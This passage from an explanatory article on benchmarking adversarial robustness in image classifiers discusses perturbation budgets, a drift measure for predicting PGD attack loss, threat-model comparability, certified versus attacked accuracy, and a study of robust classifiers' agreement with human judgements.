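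Scionis and colleagues rank networks without choosing a single ε. They take the highest accuracy that any network in the set reaches at each ε, and measure how far each network's curve falls below this frontier over the whole range. Over a common range, this gives the same ranking as the area under the curve, which equals the mean critical ε if the range covers the whole curve. The index gives all budgets equal weight, so it would place network B above network A, which is the wrong order for a user who expects only tiny perturbations.

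"Budget" can also refer to the effort of an attack at a fixed ε. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They took 42 pretrained image networks, gave each a new final layer for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, and attacked them with 10 and then 200 steps of PGD at an ℓ2 ε of 0.25. They measured the share of correctly classified images on which the true label still scored highest after the attack.

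This share fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, another transformer. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. A network's score after 10 steps did not help predict the size of its drop (rank correlation −0.006).

A different quantity from the same short attack predicted the loss much better. Let M be the lead of the true label over its closest rival on the original image, and L the largest fall in that lead that the gradient predicts within the ball. Let D₁ be the actual fall after one FGSM step and D_k the largest fall found with k steps of PGD. Huang and colleagues define

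λ = M/L, κ = (L − D₁)/L, ρ_k = (D_k − D₁)/L.

The attack fails on the image if λ + κ − 1 − ρ_k is positive, which is equivalent to M > D_k. Only the drift, ρ_k, depends on the number of PGD steps. It measures the extra damage the attack does by changing direction between steps.

For example, suppose M = 3, L = 2 and D₁ = 1.6, so that λ = 1.5 and κ = 0.2. If ten steps reduce the lead by 2.4, the drift is 0.4, the sum is 0.3 and the image survives. If 200 steps reduce it by 3.2, the drift is 0.8, the sum is −0.1 and the image fails. A large drift after ten steps suggests that a longer attack will increase the drift further.

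Across the 42 networks, the median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss. If an engineer had time to run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing those with the best short-attack scores would find five, about as many as choosing at random. Selecting networks by drift is useful because the long attack took 19 times as long as the short one.

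The study's budgets are unusually small, however. Its ℓ2 budget, spread evenly over a photograph, would change each value by about a sixth of a brightness step. Its additional ℓ∞ test used 0.375/255, which is less than half a step, so saving the altered picture with the usual 256 levels would round every change away. Huang and colleagues chose such small budgets because larger ones broke most of the networks, which had no adversarial training. Four adversarially trained networks lost no accuracy when the attack was extended from 10 to 200 steps, but at budgets far below those they are normally tested on. The drift measure also predicted failures at a larger ε with some success, with an average rank correlation of 0.6 over ten pairs of budgets.

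### Attacker knowledge, goals and queries

Some differences between threat models affect robust accuracy in a known direction. On the same images and with the same perturbation ball, a network's true robust accuracy is never higher against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one, or against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. Suppose network A keeps 70% accuracy against a black-box attack with 1,000 queries, and network B keeps 55% against a white-box attack. A's white-box robust accuracy is at most 70%, so it could be higher or lower than B's.

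Targeted success rates also depend on the number of classes. If an attacker could change the network's prediction for each image to exactly one wrong label, an untargeted attack would always succeed. An attack that must produce a randomly chosen wrong label would succeed on 11% of images with ten classes and on 0.1% with 1,000, even though the network is equally fragile in all three cases.

Researchers may describe an attack as targeted but count any error as a success. Scionis and colleagues use a target label only to guide the search and accept any wrong label, so their figures are comparable with untargeted ones. The report has to state the rule for success, since readers can't infer it from the name of the attack.

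The same number of queries can also give attackers different information. Scionis and colleagues count each run of the network and each gradient computation as one query, so 1,000 queries allow about 500 gradient steps. A black-box attacker with 1,000 queries gets 1,000 outputs and no gradients. A larger count does not always mean a stronger attack, either. With 4,000 queries, their combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks under ℓ2, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ1, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on eight networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

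Dai and colleagues include the defender's knowledge in the description of a threat model. A network trained against the attack used in the test has an advantage over one that was not, so a fair table lists the attacks each network was trained against.

### Certified figures against attacked figures

Ranking one network's certified accuracy against another's accuracy under attack is an error even when the norm and ε are the same, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If network A has a certified accuracy of 60% and network B keeps 65% under attack, A's robust accuracy could be 70% and B's 50%.

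The MNIST networks in the first section show the problem. The network with certified training had an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%, and the adversarially trained one lay between 92.79% (certified) and 95.79% (under attack). The first network ranks higher on certified accuracy, but the second ranks higher if its attacked figure is used instead. The evidence supports neither ranking, because 95.62% lies within the second network's range.

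If model A's certified accuracy is higher than model B's accuracy under attack on the same images, with the same norm and budget, A is more robust on those images. If it is lower, the comparison doesn't show which model is more robust.

### Norm-bounded robustness and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the common hope that a network with high robust accuracy recognises objects more as humans do. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers strongly disagreed, such as one favouring "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

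Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply unrecognisable.

The average score over the four classifiers had to be 50%, because whenever two of them disagreed, a person had to side with one, and only that one counted as right. A single classifier could still have scored much higher, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, but the experiment found that none of the four agreed with people noticeably more often than the others.

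The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in creating the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements on average, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. Their accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack did not correlate significantly with their agreement with people. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards people, because Reznik and colleagues selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagreed. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

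The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless for this purpose. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work with small images in which people tended to agree with a robust network over an ordinary one. The study also doesn't contradict the classifiers' robustness figures, which concern small neighbourhoods around natural photographs. Most possible pictures lie outside those neighbourhoods, and adversarial training gives no direct guidance on where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should be there.

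The best argument for norm balls is that they are a minimal test. If an attacker can make every change in an ε-ball and more, robust accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed robust accuracy in the ball. So if an attack within the ball reduces accuracy to 40%, robust accuracy against the wider threat is at most 40%. Dai and colleagues make the related point that attackers can still use known attacks after someone invents new ones.

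Robust accuracy in an ℓ∞ ball is an upper bound on robust accuracy under a wider threat model only if that threat model includes every perturbation in the ball. An attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot change every pixel of the camera image by 8/255, so a network might resist stickers well even if its ℓ∞ robust accuracy is low.

### A comparable pair and an incomparable one

Reznik and colleagues also report standard robustness figures for their four classifiers, and these can be soundly compared. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Swin-L had an accuracy of 62.3% and ConvNeXt-L had 60.1%. Both networks were tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, have just under 200 million weights and were trained for 300 epochs. Swin-L leads by 22 images. By the paired test from the section on metrics, this lead is statistically significant if the networks disagree on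 fewer than about 126 images. The number of disagreements can't be worked out from the published totals, so the lead may be due to chance.

The other two reports also look easy to compare, because both give the share of images that the network ViT-B/16 still classifies correctly under attack.

| | Reznik and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adversarial | Ordinary |
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 100 |
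| Perturbation budget | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 0.25 |
| Attack | AutoAttack | PGD, 10 steps |
| Images counted | All | Only those classified correctly before the attack |
| Counted as a failure | Any wrong label | The closest rival on the original image overtakes the true label |
| Surviving images | 49.7% | 60.1% |

The last row is misleading on its own because it makes the ordinary network look more robust than the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's 49.7% is a share of all images, and it classified only 74.7% of them correctly without an attack. Of those, 49.7/74.7, or 67%, stayed correctly classified under attack, which is more than the ordinary network's 60.1%. The choice of attack matters even more, because the ordinary network's 60.1% fell to 8.4% when the attack used 200 steps.

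No calculation can reconcile the two budgets. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.09, 24 times the other report's ℓ2 budget of 0.25. But that ℓ2 budget lets a single value change by 0.25, 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Ranking the two networks would require a new test that uses the same attack, budget, images, list of classes and rule for counting failures for both.
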